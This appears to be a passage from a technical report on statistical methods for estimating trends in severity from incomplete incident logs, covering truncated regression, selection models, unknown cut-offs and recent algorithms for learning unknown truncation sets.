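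Sometimes the office knows how many reports it rejected but not when. *Estimating the Mean and Variance of Normal Populations* (Cohen, 1950) treats partial counts as a separate problem, for samples cut off at both ends where only the total number of missing observations is known. In the running example, an undated total of 2,318 unlogged cases reduces the standard error of the slope to 0.073, even if the analyst knows nothing about how exposure changed from year to year. A wrong fit would place most of the missing cases in year 0, and the total limits how many there can be.

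A count of the unlogged cases also helps in more flexible models. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of the Mean of a Function* (2026) lets the cases' underlying parameters follow any distribution, so several distributions can fit the data equally well. If there is at least one censored case, all the best-fitting distributions give the same probability that a case goes unobserved. With truncated data, where the unobserved cases aren't counted, the best fits are only guaranteed to give the same ratio of each observed score's density to the probability of being observed, so they may imply quite different numbers of missing cases.

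### When something other than the score decides

Tobit assumes that a case enters the log exactly when its score reaches the cut-off. But a mild incident at a famous company may get written up while a serious one at an obscure company does not. Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, offers a method for this situation. It gives each case a second quantity, which can be read here as the attention it attracts:

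attention = a + u

Here a depends on observable characteristics such as the date and the size of the company, and u is normal noise with variance 1. The case enters the log if its attention is above zero. In the usual version of the model, u and the noise in the score, ε, are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The mean score of logged cases is then

logged mean = μ + ρσλ(−a)

If ρ is zero, attention is unrelated to unexplained severity, and using only the logged cases does not bias least squares. The formula reduces to the one for a sharp cut-off when ρ is 1 and a equals (μ − c)/σ.

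Heckman treats the bias as the result of omitting the variable λ(−a), and corrects it in two steps. First, he uses a probit regression on all cases to estimate how the chance of being logged depends on the characteristics, which gives a value of λ for each logged case. Then he regresses the logged scores on the date and λ by least squares. The coefficient on the date estimates β, and the coefficient on λ estimates ρσ.

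The first step needs the characteristics of the unlogged cases, but not their scores. Every case in a truncated log has the same outcome, "logged", so a probit regression could fit the data perfectly by setting every probability to 1. It couldn't estimate how a case's characteristics affect its chance of being logged. For example, an analyst can't learn that incidents at small companies tend to go unlogged without some record of the unlogged incidents at those companies.

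Even with that record, the second step can fail if date is the only characteristic. In the running example, λ falls almost linearly over the three years, from 2.37 to 1.53 to 0.80. Date and λ are therefore almost perfectly correlated, and a regression on both can separate their effects only through a bend of 0.12 in λ. The standard error of the slope is 0.66, about 14 times the Tobit figure from the same cases and counts, even before allowing for error in the first step. The logged means are also consistent with ρ = 0 if the true trend rises slowly and bends upwards a little.

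A variable that affects logging but not severity removes this dependence on the bend. Suppose the logging office is short-staffed in some weeks, for reasons unrelated to incidents, and logs 2.3% of cases in those weeks and 50% in the others. Within a single year, the mean logged score should then differ between the two kinds of week by 1.58ρσ. If it does not differ, the unexplained part of severity had no effect on logging. The argument requires staffing to be unrelated to severity, which the data cannot confirm. It fails if the office calls in more staff when serious incidents arrive.

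Estimates of ρ from real data can be very imprecise. Greene applies the method to 753 married women, 428 of whom had a wage. The two-step estimate of ρ was 0.049. Maximum likelihood gave 0.027 with a standard error of 0.18, so the data were compatible with a correlation of −0.3 or +0.3. Greene notes that the two methods often give widely different estimates, and that the two-step estimate can fall outside the range from −1 to 1.

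### What to record

An office that cannot score every case can still keep records that take less work. The table shows how much each kind of record would help estimate the trend in the running example, assuming a sharp, known cut-off and normally distributed noise.

| Kept in addition to the 682 logged cases | Standard error of the slope | Standard error of σ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.21 | 0.085 |
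| Total number of unlogged cases, undated | 0.073 | 0.056 |
| Number of runs each year, of which an unknown but constant share produce a case | 0.049 | 0.067 |
| Number of unlogged cases each year | 0.046 | 0.031 |
| Scores of 30 random unlogged cases, 10 a year, without counts | 0.12 | 0.047 |
| Scores of 150 random unlogged cases, 50 a year, without counts | 0.081 | 0.032 |
| Yearly counts and the 150 scores | 0.039 | 0.025 |
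| Scores of all 3,000 cases | 0.022 | 0.013 |

The third row matters because an AI developer is more likely to know how many times a system ran than how many minor incidents it caused. Most runs produce no incident, but if the proportion that do stays constant, it cancels when the analyst compares one year with another, and the slope is nearly as precise as with a true count of cases. This is a strong assumption. If the proportion doubled over the two years, the estimated slope would be too high by roughly 0.2, about four standard errors, because the analyst would attribute the extra logged cases to rising severity.

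Scoring a small random sample of cases from below the cut-off makes the estimate of σ much more precise. Thirty scored cases reduce its standard error from 0.085 to 0.047, enough to estimate σ to within about 10% either way. Without the log, the same precision would require a random sample of about 220 cases from the whole population. The two sources complement each other because the log covers only the upper tail and the sample covers only the rest. In year 0, the log contains 23 cases, and scoring another 23 from the 977 unlogged cases would reduce the standard error of σ from 1.1 to 0.10.

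If the slope is the main interest, more of the sample should come from the early years. Taking all 30 cases from year 0 would give the slope a standard error of 0.10 instead of 0.12 and make the estimate of σ only slightly less precise. This is possible only if the office still has its old rejected reports.

With both a sample and yearly counts, the analyst can drop the assumption of normal noise. The mean of all cases is then a weighted average of two things that the office can measure:

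mean of all cases = logged share × logged mean + unlogged share × sample mean

In year 0 the unlogged cases average 2.94, so this gives 0.023 × 5.37 + 0.977 × 2.94, which is 3.00 if the inputs are not rounded first. With 50 sampled cases a year, the slope of a line through the three yearly means has a standard error of about 0.07. That is larger than the 0.039 in the table, but the method doesn't depend on the shape of the noise or require a sharp cut-off. It works even if a reviewer chose arbitrarily which cases to log, as long as the sample is drawn at random from all the unlogged cases.

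Random selection is essential because if staff keep the rejected reports they find interesting, their choices act as a second logging rule. If the office in the example had kept every twentieth rejected report regardless of content, it would have had about 116 cases to score.

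## What can be recovered when the logging rule is unknown

If the logging rule was a sharp cut-off, an analyst can estimate the cut-off from the logged scores, then estimate the slope and noise variance as before. If the office logged each case with an unknown probability that depended on its score, the analyst can still tell whether severity was rising but, in practice, not how fast. If that probability could also have changed over time in any way, the log is compatible with any trend. These results all assume normally distributed noise.

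### A fixed cut-off that nobody wrote down

Suppose an office has always logged exactly the cases that score at least c, but the analyst does not know c. No logged score can lie below c, so the smallest one is an obvious estimate, though slightly too high, and it is also the maximum likelihood estimate. Each case contributes −log(1 − Φ(z)) to the truncated log-likelihood, and this term grows as c rises because the model then spreads its probability over a smaller range. The likelihood therefore rises until c passes the smallest logged score, when it drops to zero because the log then contains a case with zero probability under the model. Zuehlke (2003), in *Estimation of a Tobit model with unknown censoring threshold*, showed that the smallest observed score is the maximum likelihood estimate for censored data too.

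The size of the error follows from the density of a logged score at the cut-off itself, which is λ(z)/σ. The chance that a logged case exceeds the cut-off by less than a small amount δ is therefore about λ(z)δ/σ. For n logged cases, with λ̄ as the average of λ(z) over them,

chance that the smallest logged score exceeds c + δ ≈ exp(−nλ̄δ/σ)

The gap between the smallest logged score and the cut-off thus follows an exponential distribution with mean σ/(nλ̄). In the running example, λ̄ is 1.02, so the gap averages about 0.01 across logs of 100 cases and is below 0.03 in 95% of them. For the full 682 cases, the average is 0.0014.

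This error shrinks as 1/n, whereas errors in the slope and the noise scale shrink only as 1/√n. Carson and Sun (2007), in *The Tobit Model with a Non-zero Threshold*, proved that in large samples the other estimates are as precise as if the cut-off were known. Their proof covers censored data, but they note that the approach also applies to truncated regression. In the running example, using the smallest score as the cut-off instead of 5 shifts the estimated slope by about 0.01 on average, far less than its standard error of 0.21.

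Carson and Sun also ran simulations modelled on car purchases, with 500 buyers, a noise scale of 1,000 and two true slopes of 1. Amounts below 15,000 were recorded as zero. A Tobit model with its limit set at zero gave estimates of about 5.3 for both slopes. With the limit set at the smallest recorded purchase, the average estimates were 1.00, and the standard errors were almost the same as with the true limit. Heckman's two-step method, which does not use the cut-off, also gave nearly correct slopes, but with about twice the standard error.

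Their real data came from a Dutch charity appeal in which the smallest gift was 2 guilders. Assuming a limit of 1 guilder instead made most of the coefficients about 30% larger. The 99% confidence interval for the limit ran from 1.99 to 2 guilders. This interval is suspiciously narrow because donors tend to give round sums, while the exponential formula assumes any amount is possible.

A log may also have an upper limit, for example if the office passes its most serious cases to another agency. Zuehlke (2020), in *Estimation of a Two-Limit Tobit model with generalized Box–Cox transformation*, uses the smallest and largest uncensored values to estimate the two unknown limits of a Tobit model. More complicated sets of loggable scores require a learning algorithm and some restriction on the set. Kouridakis and colleagues point out that estimation is impossible if the set can be anything.

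### Rounding and stray entries

If reviewers give only whole-number scores, the smallest logged score is 5 however many cases the log contains, so the gap between that score and the cut-off no longer shrinks as the log grows. The cut-off on the underlying scale is also unclear. It is 4.5 if the office applied its rule to the rounded score, but it could lie anywhere between 4.5 and 5.5 if the office applied a finer judgement and rounded only for the record.

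Small errors in the assumed cut-off matter when truncation is heavy. In the running example, an analyst who enters a cut-off of 4.9 instead of 5 gets a slope of about 0.6 and a noise scale of about 0.8, even with unlimited data. Because the log contains no cases between 4.9 and 5, the fit places too much of the population above the cut-off.

A stray entry does even more damage. If a typing error puts a single case with a score of 2 into the log, the smallest score, and therefore the estimated cut-off, becomes 2. That is so far below nearly all the data that the correction for truncation almost vanishes, and the estimated slope falls to roughly the least-squares value of 0.25.

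Random errors in scoring are harmless if the office applied its cut-off to the same score that it recorded, because σ includes them as part of the noise. But if staff decided on a first impression and a reviewer assigned the score later, the log will include some cases below the intended cut-off and omit some above it, which blurs the cut-off in the recorded scores.

Analysts can impose a higher cut-off of their own. If they discard every logged case below 5.5, the cut-off for the remaining cases is exactly 5.5, regardless of how cases near 5 were logged. This works as long as the office logged all cases above 5.5, or a constant share of them. With whole-number scores, analysts can drop the lowest score and treat each remaining one as an interval, so that a 6 means anything from 5.5 to 6.5. The higher cut-off makes the estimate less precise. In the running example, 382 of the 682 cases score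 at least 5.5, and the standard error of the slope rises from 0.21 to 0.38 if their scores are unrounded. Analysts can also repeat the analysis with several imposed cut-offs as a check, because the estimates should agree apart from sampling error.

### A cut-off that moves

A sharp cut-off can change between periods without causing much trouble. When groups have different unknown limits, Carson and Sun suggest estimating each limit by the smallest score in the group, and for an incident log the groups can be periods. In the running example, the smallest recorded score is above the cut-off by an average of 0.019 in year 0, 0.004 in year 1 and 0.0025 in year 2. If an office lowered its cut-off from 6 to 5, the smallest score would therefore drop from just above 6 to just above 5. The analyst then uses each period's estimated cut-off in the truncated likelihood, as if the office had published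 it.

This requires the cut-off to stay constant within each period. Suppose the true mean is 4 and σ is 1 throughout a year, and the office lowers its cut-off from 6 to 5 halfway through. The smallest score of the year is about 5, but the first half contributes only cases above 6, so the logged mean is 5.63, compared with 5.53 if the cut-off had been 5 all year. An analyst who knew σ and assumed a cut-off of 5 all year would estimate a population mean of about 4.5.

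Shorter periods reduce this risk but contain fewer cases. The log gains only about two cases a month in year 0, and the average monthly gap would be about 0.2. Errors half that size already distort the slope badly. In the extreme, if every case could have its own unknown cut-off, each group would contain only one score, and the log would provide no information about the population beyond that score.

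### A reporting probability that depends on the score

Many offices have no sharp cut-off. Suppose that a case with score y enters the log with probability p(y), an unknown function that stays the same over time. The density of a logged score at date t is then proportional to

p(y) exp(−(y − α − βt)²/(2σ²))

Multiplying out the square and dropping factors that do not involve y leaves

[p(y) exp(−y²/(2σ²) + αy/σ²)] × exp((β/σ²)ty)

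The bracket contains everything that depends on the score but not on the date. Since p(y) is unknown, the bracket is an unknown function of y, in which a change in p(y) can offset a change in σ or α. Only the last factor links scores to dates, and it depends on β and σ only through β/σ². The log therefore identifies β/σ² and, because σ² is positive, the sign of the trend, but not the slope β or the noise variance σ².

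The log in the running example could also have come from a very different history. Suppose the mean rises from 4 to 4.5 to 5, the noise scale is 0.71 instead of 1, and the yearly numbers of cases are 23,400, 49,600 and 63,700 instead of 1,000. The office logs no cases that score below 5, 1.1% of those that score 5, 1.8% of those that score 6, 8.2% of those that score 7 and all that score 8. In every year, both histories give the same expected number of logged cases at each score from 5 to 8. Scores above 8 hardly matter, since the log contains only one or two of them.

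The slope β is 1 in the original history and 0.5 in the alternative, while β/σ² is 1 in both. If the score were the base-2 logarithm of the length of the task that an AI system completed, the doubling time, 1/β, would be one year in the original history and two years in the alternative.

An analyst can still estimate β/σ² well from the log. Among logged cases with score y, the ratio of year 2 cases to year 1 cases is a constant times exp(βy/σ²), because p(y) is the same in both years and cancels. In the running example, this ratio is 1.6 at a score of 5, 4.5 at 6 and 12.2 at 7, so each extra point multiplies it by about 2.7, which is exp(1). The analyst can fit this pattern by logistic regression, with year as the outcome and score as the explanatory variable. Using all three years, the standard error of β/σ² is 0.174, compared with 0.173 if the cut-off were known. Knowing the cut-off therefore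 barely improves the estimate of β/σ², but it lets the analyst separate β from σ².

### Comparing logged cases in pairs

Another way to remove p(y) is to compare cases two at a time, which also works when every case has a different date. Take two logged cases, with dates t₁ and t₂ and scores y₁ and y₂. Suppose that someone reveals the two dates and the two scores but not which score belongs to which date. The probability of the true pairing is its likelihood divided by the sum of the likelihoods of both possible pairings. Each likelihood contains p(y₁)p(y₂), the same squared terms and the same normalizing constants, so all of these cancel and leave

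probability of the true pairing = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β/σ²)(t₁ − t₂)(y₁ − y₂)))

If β/σ² is 1 and two cases are two years and one point apart, there is an 88% chance that the later one has the higher score. Multiplying the probabilities of the observed orders over all pairs gives a pairwise pseudolikelihood, and the analyst chooses the value of β/σ² that maximizes it. Liang and Qin proposed this approach in *Regression analysis under non‐standard situations* (2000) for several kinds of selective data, including surveys that choose people by their outcomes and meta-analyses affected by publication bias.

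*Sufficient Identification Conditions and Semiparametric Estimation under Missing Not at Random Mechanisms* (Guo, Zhao and Nabi, 2023) shows that for normal data the calculation is a logistic regression without an intercept, with one observation for each pair. The 682 cases in the example form 232,221 pairs. These pairs are not independent, because each case belongs to 681 of them, so the standard error reported by the regression software is far too small. Guo and colleagues derive a valid one. They also note that pairwise estimates are generally inefficient, and that comparing cases in larger groups improves precision but takes more computing time.

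The rule can even change over time, provided that each change multiplies the reporting probability by the same factor at every score. *A Likelihood Ratio Framework for High Dimensional Semiparametric Regression* (Ning, Zhao and Liu, 2014) allows the reporting probability to be one function of the score multiplied by another function of the explanatory variables, here the date. If an office doubles its staff and becomes twice as likely to log a case at every severity, the factor of two cancels in the same way as p(y).

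### What a record of exposure adds

Neither method uses the number of cases that could have entered the log. If the analyst knows how that number changed, the slope becomes identifiable even though p(y) remains unknown. Let N be the number of cases that occur at date t, logged or not. The logarithm of the expected number of logged cases with score y is, apart from a constant,

log N + log p(y) − (y − α − βt)²/(2σ²)

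The slope β and σ² can be found by following this quantity at one fixed score over three equally spaced dates. The term log p(y) does not change, and if N is constant, only −β²t²/(2σ²) curves over time, so the growth of the logarithm falls by β²/σ² from one interval to the next. In the running example, the number of logged cases per point of severity at a score of 5 goes from 54 to 242 to 399. The logarithm rises by 1.5 and then by 0.5, so its growth falls by 1 and β²/σ² is 1. Dividing this by β/σ², which is also 1, gives a slope of 1, so σ² is 1 as well.

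The method still works if the total number of cases grows by the same percentage each year, because log N is then a straight line in time, and the analyst need not know the rate. But the method is imprecise and depends heavily on this assumption. When the analyst uses all the scores, the standard error of the slope is about 0.3. If the number of cases doubled in the first interval and quadrupled in the second, an analyst who assumed steady growth would estimate a slope of 0.3 instead of 1.

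Methods for other kinds of missing data rely on similar information. *A Versatile Estimation Procedure without Estimating the Nonignorable Missingness Mechanism* (2019) avoids modelling the reporting probability by using a "shadow variable", which is related to the score but has no separate influence on reporting. Date is a shadow variable here if p(y) does not change over time. However, the procedure also needs the distribution of the explanatory variable over all cases, which a truncated log does not provide.

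### When reporting never becomes less likely as severity rises

An analyst may be willing to assume that a more severe case is at least as likely to enter the log as a less severe one. This would hold, for example, if several editors each had a private cut-off and cases reached them at random. A case's reporting probability would then be the share of editors whose cut-off is at or below its score. *Censored Regression Models with Unobserved Stochastic Censoring Thresholds* covers random thresholds of this kind for censored data.

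In principle, this assumption is enough to identify β and σ. The logging probability never falls as the score rises and cannot exceed one, so it must level off at one or some lower value. At sufficiently high scores, the logarithm of the density of logged scores is therefore −(y − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, a parabola whose curvature gives σ² and whose peak gives μ. Two populations with different noise scales cannot produce the same log, because the ratio of their densities goes to zero or infinity as the score rises, and two logging rules that both level off cannot cancel that change.

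*Identifiability of Normal and Normal Mixture Models With Nonignorable Missing Data* (Miao, Ding and Geng, 2015) uses this argument in a related problem. The paper assumes that the missing cases are counted and that the reporting probability has a known form, such as a logistic curve, with unknown parameters. It proves that the variance is always identified, and that the mean is also identified if the analyst knows whether reporting rises or falls with the score.

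Without that knowledge, the mean can remain ambiguous. Their example compares two populations, each with a variance of 1. In the first, the mean is 1 and the odds that a case is reported rise by a factor of 2.7 with each point. In the second, the mean is 2 and the odds fall by the same factor. The observed data are identical, including the share of missing cases. For an incident log, it may be reasonable to rule out falling odds. The part of their proof that compares the tails uses neither the count nor the exact form of the rule, so it also applies to a truncated log with an unknown rule whose reporting odds never fall.

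But identification through the tail depends on very rare cases. If an analyst knew the score at which reporting levels off, the safest method would be to use that score as a known cut-off and discard every case below it. The table shows the results this method would give in the running example.

| Score at which reporting levels off (at 100%) | Logged cases at or above it | Standard error of the slope |
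|---|---|---|
| 5 | 682 | 0.21 |
| 5.5 | 382 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 183 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 24 | nearly 4 |

The discarded cases still provide information about β/σ², but using it would leave the standard error in the last row at about 2. An analyst who does not know where reporting levels off is worse off. In the alternative history with a slope of 0.5, the reporting probability never falls and reaches 100% at a score of 8. Only cases above 8 distinguish this history from the original. A log of this size would contain on average 1.4 such cases if the slope were 1, and 0.7 if it were 0.5.

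Miao and colleagues found in simulations that choosing the wrong form for the reporting curve had little effect on the estimated mean. This is limited reassurance for a truncated log, because their samples included a count of the missing cases and only 30% to 40% of the scores were missing.

### A rule that depends on both score and date

The methods that cancel p(y) fail if reporting of severe cases changes over time relative to reporting of mild ones. Suppose that each year multiplies the reporting probability by a further factor of exp(sy), apart from a change that is the same for all scores. A positive s means that the office becomes more selective, increasingly favouring severe cases. The part of the density that links scores to dates becomes

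exp((β/σ² + s)ty)

Only the sum β/σ² + s is identifiable from the log. A sum of 1 could come entirely from rising severity, entirely from growing selectivity, or from any combination of the two.

The log in the running example could therefore come from a world where severity has no trend. In that world, the mean stays at 3 and the noise scale stays at 1, but the number of cases grows enormously. The office still ignores every case below 5, and it can no longer keep up with the milder cases above 5.

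| Constant-severity history | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that occur | 1,000 | 90,000 | 2,980,000 |
| Mean score of all cases | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of logging a case that scores 5 | 100% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Chance of logging a case that scores 6 | 100% | 14% | 1.8% |
| Chance of logging a case that scores 7 | 100% | 37% | 14% |
| Chance of logging a case that scores 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

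At a score of 6 in year 2, the running example has an expected 1,000 × φ(1), or 242, logged cases per point. The constant-severity history has 2,980,000 × φ(3) × 0.018, which is also 242 when the factors are not rounded. The expected numbers match at every score from 5 to 8 in every year. Over that range, the two logs therefore have the same expected size, mean scores and scatter, and no statistical method that uses only those cases can distinguish them. Above 8, the running example would produce 1.4 logged cases on average and the constant-severity history 0.9.

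An analyst with usage data might reject growth of 90-fold and then 33-fold as implausible, but much smaller changes would still explain half of the apparent trend. For example, if the number of cases rose from 1,000 to 8,400 to 33,000 and the office became more selective at half the rate, the true slope would be 0.5.

The construction works for any other path of the mean, including a falling one. The analyst picks the path, divides the expected number of logged cases at each score and date by the density of the chosen population, and treats the result as the reporting probability. Over a limited range of scores, the analyst can always keep this probability below one by assuming that enough cases occurred. So if the logging rule can depend freely on both score and date, even the sign of β is not identified, and a larger log does not help.

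Outside evidence about the rule can still narrow the possibilities. If it shows that s lies between −0.3 and 0.3, an estimate of 1 for the sum implies that β/σ² lies between 0.7 and 1.3, apart from sampling error, so severity was rising. The random sample of rejected reports described earlier would provide such evidence, because it shows how likely the office was to reject a case with a given score in each year.

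The table lists what the logged cases identify under each rule, assuming normal noise and a straight trend.

| Logging rule | What the logged cases identify | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp cut-off, known | α, β and σ | Little information about σ when truncation is heavy |
| Sharp cut-off, constant but unknown | α, β, σ and the cut-off | Rounded scores and stray entries |
| Sharp cut-off, unknown and different in each period | α, β, σ and every cut-off | Each period needs enough cases and a constant cut-off |
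| Unknown p(y), constant over time or changing by the same factor at all scores | β/σ², and so the sign of β | Slope, noise variance and doubling time remain unknown |
| Unknown p(y), constant over time, with the number of cases growing at a steady rate | β and σ | Irregular growth biases the slope |
| Unknown p(y), constant over time and never falling as the score rises | α, β and σ in principle | Depends on a few extreme cases; in practice often only β/σ² |
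| Unknown probability that depends freely on score and date | Neither β nor its sign | More cases do not help |

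## Algorithms that learn the logging rule from the logged cases

A logging rule can have several sharp cut-offs. An office might log scores from 5 to 5.6 and scores of at least 6.6, because another team handles the cases in between and keeps its own files. If nobody wrote that rule down, an analyst can learn only one of the three cut-offs from the smallest logged score. Since 2019, computer scientists have published algorithms that estimate the whole set of loggable scores together with the trend. They can succeed only if the set is fairly simple, and their guarantees require far more cases than any incident log is likely to hold. The regression versions also assume that the analyst knows the noise variance.

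### Why the set has to be simple

In the running example, σ is 1, the true mean rises from 3 to 4 to 5, and the office logs every score from 5 up. In a second history, the mean rises from 4 to 5 to 6, and the office logs only the scores that fall in certain very narrow strips of the scale above 5. It logs nearly all the strips close to 5, 37% of those near 6, 14% near 7 and 5% near 8. These percentages offset the extra point in the mean, so apart from the gaps between the logged strips, the logged scores follow the same distribution in every year as in the first history. If the strips are so narrow that no strip is likely to contain two logged cases, the gaps can't be detected from the log either.

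A large enough log would reveal the gaps in any particular set of strips, but finer strips would require a larger log, so no sample size is enough for every set. Constantinos Daskalakis, Themis Gouleakis, Christos Tzamos and Manolis Zampetakis proved in 2018 that it is impossible to estimate the mean to any desired accuracy when the set is arbitrary and unknown. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) gives the two ways to avoid this problem: a procedure for checking whether a given score would enter the log, or a limit on how complex the set can be.

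The slope, however, is 1 in both histories. A set of strips is an unknown reporting probability p(y) that takes only the values 0 and 1, so the log still identifies β/σ². If σ is 1, that ratio is the slope, and the logistic regression described earlier estimates it almost as precisely as if the exact rule were known. Without knowing the strips, an analyst can't determine the level of the trend line, or therefore the share of cases that go unlogged. When σ is known, learning the set mainly helps the analyst estimate the level.

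One way to limit complexity is to assume that the set consists of at most k intervals, for a known k. It then has at most 2k limits to find, and Kontonis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2019), in *Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation*, showed that this kind of restriction makes estimation possible. Their argument starts from a guess at the mean and variance. Given the guess, the most likely set is the smallest one that contains every logged score, where "smallest" means holding the least of the guessed population. The reason is the same as for the smallest logged score in the case of a single cut-off: a smaller set spreads the model's probability less thinly. Once the log has somewhat more than k/ε cases, any k intervals that contain all of them will miss at most a share ε of the logged population. (In this section ε is an error that the analyst is willing to accept, not the noise.)

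Kontonis and colleagues then repeat this for a fine grid of guesses and keep the best one. No choice of set can make a clearly wrong guess fit well, because they prove that two clearly different normal populations never produce nearly the same truncated distribution. With d measurements per case, the method needs about d²/ε² + k/ε cases, multiplied by a factor that grows as the share of logged cases falls. They also show that some limit on the set's complexity is unavoidable, because for one family of very intricate sets, no algorithm can find the mean to within one noise scale from far fewer than 2^(d/2) cases.

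### Three algorithms for regression

The grid search needs few cases but a lot of computation, because the number of guesses grows exponentially in d². Kontonis and colleagues also gave a faster algorithm that approximates the unknown set with polynomials. It requires the measurements to be uncorrelated or nearly so, but a trend makes dates and scores correlated.

*Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians*, by Jane Lee, Anay Mehrotra and Manolis Zampetakis, removed that restriction in 2024, which led to an algorithm for regression. The algorithm treats each case's features (the explanatory variables, such as its date) and its score as one draw from a joint normal distribution. The features must therefore be normally distributed, but the logging rule may depend on them as well as on the score.

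In February 2026, Kouridakis and colleagues dropped the requirement that features be normally distributed. Their features need only be sub-Gaussian, meaning extreme values are no more common than under some bell curve. Dates within a fixed period always meet this condition. Their model assumes that the score alone determines whether a case is logged, so it cannot represent an office that logs a given score only some of the time.

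| Regression algorithm | Features | Unknown rule | Noise variance | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kontonis and colleagues, 2019 | Normal | k intervals of scores | See below | about k(d/ε)^d |
| Lee and colleagues, 2024 | Normal | Set of limited complexity, in features and score | Fixed at 1 | d to a power that grows with k and 1/ε |
| Kouridakis and colleagues, 2026 | Sub-Gaussian | k intervals of scores | Fixed at 1 | Polynomial in d, k and 1/ε |

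Kouridakis and colleagues attribute the first running time to the 2019 method when they apply it to regression. In the second row, the desired accuracy appears in the exponent, so each improvement in accuracy greatly increases the running time. Ilias Diakonikolas and co-authors proved in 2024 that a broad class of algorithms cannot avoid this for some sets in many dimensions. The 2026 algorithm avoids it because it only has to learn a set on a line.

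### Learning from positive examples only

A log contains only what learning theorists call positive examples, which here are the scores that the office logged. A single interval is easy to learn, because the analyst can take the stretch from the lowest logged score to the highest. With two intervals, an empty stretch between logged scores may mean that the office doesn't log those scores or that they rarely occur. Balas Natarajan showed in 1987 that this ambiguity makes unions of two or more intervals unlearnable from positive examples alone, unless the learner knows something about how often each value occurs.

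François Denis showed in 1998 that knowing the distribution of all cases, logged or not, is enough. For a truncated log that is circular, because the distribution of all cases is what the analyst wants to estimate. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) provides a weaker substitute, a reference distribution that may be quite wrong as long as it doesn't neglect any region where real cases are common. Apart from a constant factor, the condition for every set of scores is

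share of real cases in the set ≤ (share of reference cases in the set)^(1/q)

If q is 2, a region with 10% of the real cases must have at least 1% of the reference cases. A larger q allows a worse reference distribution.

### The 2026 algorithm, step by step

Kouridakis and colleagues build their reference distribution from an ordinary least-squares line, which their algorithm fits to the logged cases as if nothing were missing. They prove that this warm start, though biased, lies within a bounded distance of the true coefficients. For each logged case, the algorithm then draws a simulated score from an untruncated normal distribution with variance 1, centered on the fitted line at that case's date. Some of these simulated scores fall inside the loggable set and others fall outside it.

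Next, the algorithm sorts the logged scores and counts the simulated scores in each gap between neighbours. Since a gap contains no logged scores, one with many simulated scores probably lies outside the set. If it lies inside, logged cases must rarely fall there, or one would have turned up, so removing the gap does little harm. The algorithm discards the gaps with the most simulated scores and keeps the rest of the range from the lowest logged score to the highest.

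In a year when the true mean is 5 and σ is 1, ten cases at typical positions in the log of the office that records scores from 5 to 5.6 and from 6.6 up would score 5.05, 5.10, 5.20, 5.25, 5.30, 5.40, 5.50, 5.55, 6.75 and 7.20. With a single date, the least-squares fit is their mean, 5.63. The table shows where 100 scores simulated around 5.63 would fall on average, leaving out the 28 below 5.05 and the 6 above 7.20.

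| Gap between logged scores | Simulated scores in the gap |
|---|---|
| 5.05 to 5.10 | 2 |
| 5.10 to 5.20 | 4 |
| 5.20 to 5.25 | 2 |
| 5.25 to 5.30 | 2 |
| 5.30 to 5.40 | 4 |
| 5.40 to 5.50 | 4 |
| 5.50 to 5.55 | 2 |
| 5.55 to 6.75 | 40 |
| 6.75 to 7.20 | 7 |

The gap from 5.55 to 6.75 stands out even though the simulation used a mean 0.63 too high. Discarding the gap leaves two intervals, 5.05 to 5.55 and 6.75 to 7.20, which lie inside the true intervals.

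The last step estimates the trend with the truncated likelihood, using the learned set in place of the true one. A logged case outside the learned set would have zero probability and make the whole likelihood zero, so the algorithm leaves such cases out. It then runs the same kind of gradient descent as the algorithm for a known rule. The search stays within a fixed distance of the warm start, where the negative log-likelihood curves enough to have a well-defined minimum. Errors in the learned set can shift that minimum away from the true coefficients. The proof bounds the shift by a multiple of the sixth root of the set's error, so halving the bound requires reducing that error by a factor of 64.

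In the ten-case example, the estimated mean depends heavily on the assumed set:

| Assumed set of loggable scores | Estimated mean (true value 5) |
|---|---|
| All scores (the warm start) | 5.63 |
| 5 and above | 4.46 |
| 5.05 to 5.55 and 6.75 to 7.20 (learned) | 5.36 |
| 5.05 to 5.55 and 6.75 and above | 5.02 |
| 5 to 5.6 and 6.6 and above (true) | 5.00 |

An analyst who noticed the lower limit but missed the hole would underestimate the mean by half a point, and more data would not correct the error. Using the learned set gives an estimate that is too high, mostly because the set stops at the highest logged score. If the analyst knows that the office logs all the most severe cases, leaving the top interval open removes nearly all of that error. The cases in this example sit at typical positions, but with a random sample of ten, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.44 even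 with the true set.

### How many cases the guarantee requires

The example used two intervals (k = 2) and discarded k − 1 = 1 gap. The proven version discards (k − 1)/m^q gaps, where m is the share of cases that the learned set may misclassify. It discards more because the simulated scores may be sparse in a region where unlogged cases are common, so that a real hole does not stand out. With m at 0.2 and q at 1, it would discard five gaps, which in the ten-case log would leave only three narrow intervals with a total width of 0.2. Discarding five gaps is harmless only when each gap contains a tiny share of the cases, which requires a large log.

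For the whole algorithm, Kouridakis and colleagues give the sample size as

n = k(d/ε)^E, with E of the order of (w + b)⁶/(r⁴a²)

up to constants and logarithms in E. Here d is the number of coefficients and ε is the permitted error in them. The spread of the features is w, which the theorem takes to be at least 1, and b is a limit on the size of their mean. The share of all cases that enter the log is at least a. Finally, r² measures how much the logged cases vary: it is the smallest mean square, over all directions, of the features among them. None of these quantities is the noise scale.

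When the logging rule is known, the required number of cases grows only as d/ε², as Daskalakis and colleagues had found, although the constant factor can still be huge. Halving the error then takes four times as many cases, compared with 2^E times as many when the rule is unknown. The 2026 result is polynomial in the sense that the exponent E does not depend on d, k or ε, but E quadruples each time the logged share a is halved.

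For the running example, with dates measured from the middle year, w is about 1.05, b is 1, r² is 0.17 and a is 0.23. The expression for E comes to about 47,000. Much of that size arises because the proof is conservative. The least-squares line in this example is about 1.7 away from the true coefficients, but the general bound on the warm start allows a distance of 38, and the exponent q grows with the square of that distance.

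Even with a nearly perfect warm start, the guarantee would require an impractical number of cases. The algorithm's settings make the permitted set error m proportional to ε⁸/d³. For a slope accurate to 0.2 (ε) and two coefficients (d), m is about 0.0000003 before other factors reduce it further. Learning the set that accurately takes on the order of 1/m² cases when q is 1, or about ten trillion.

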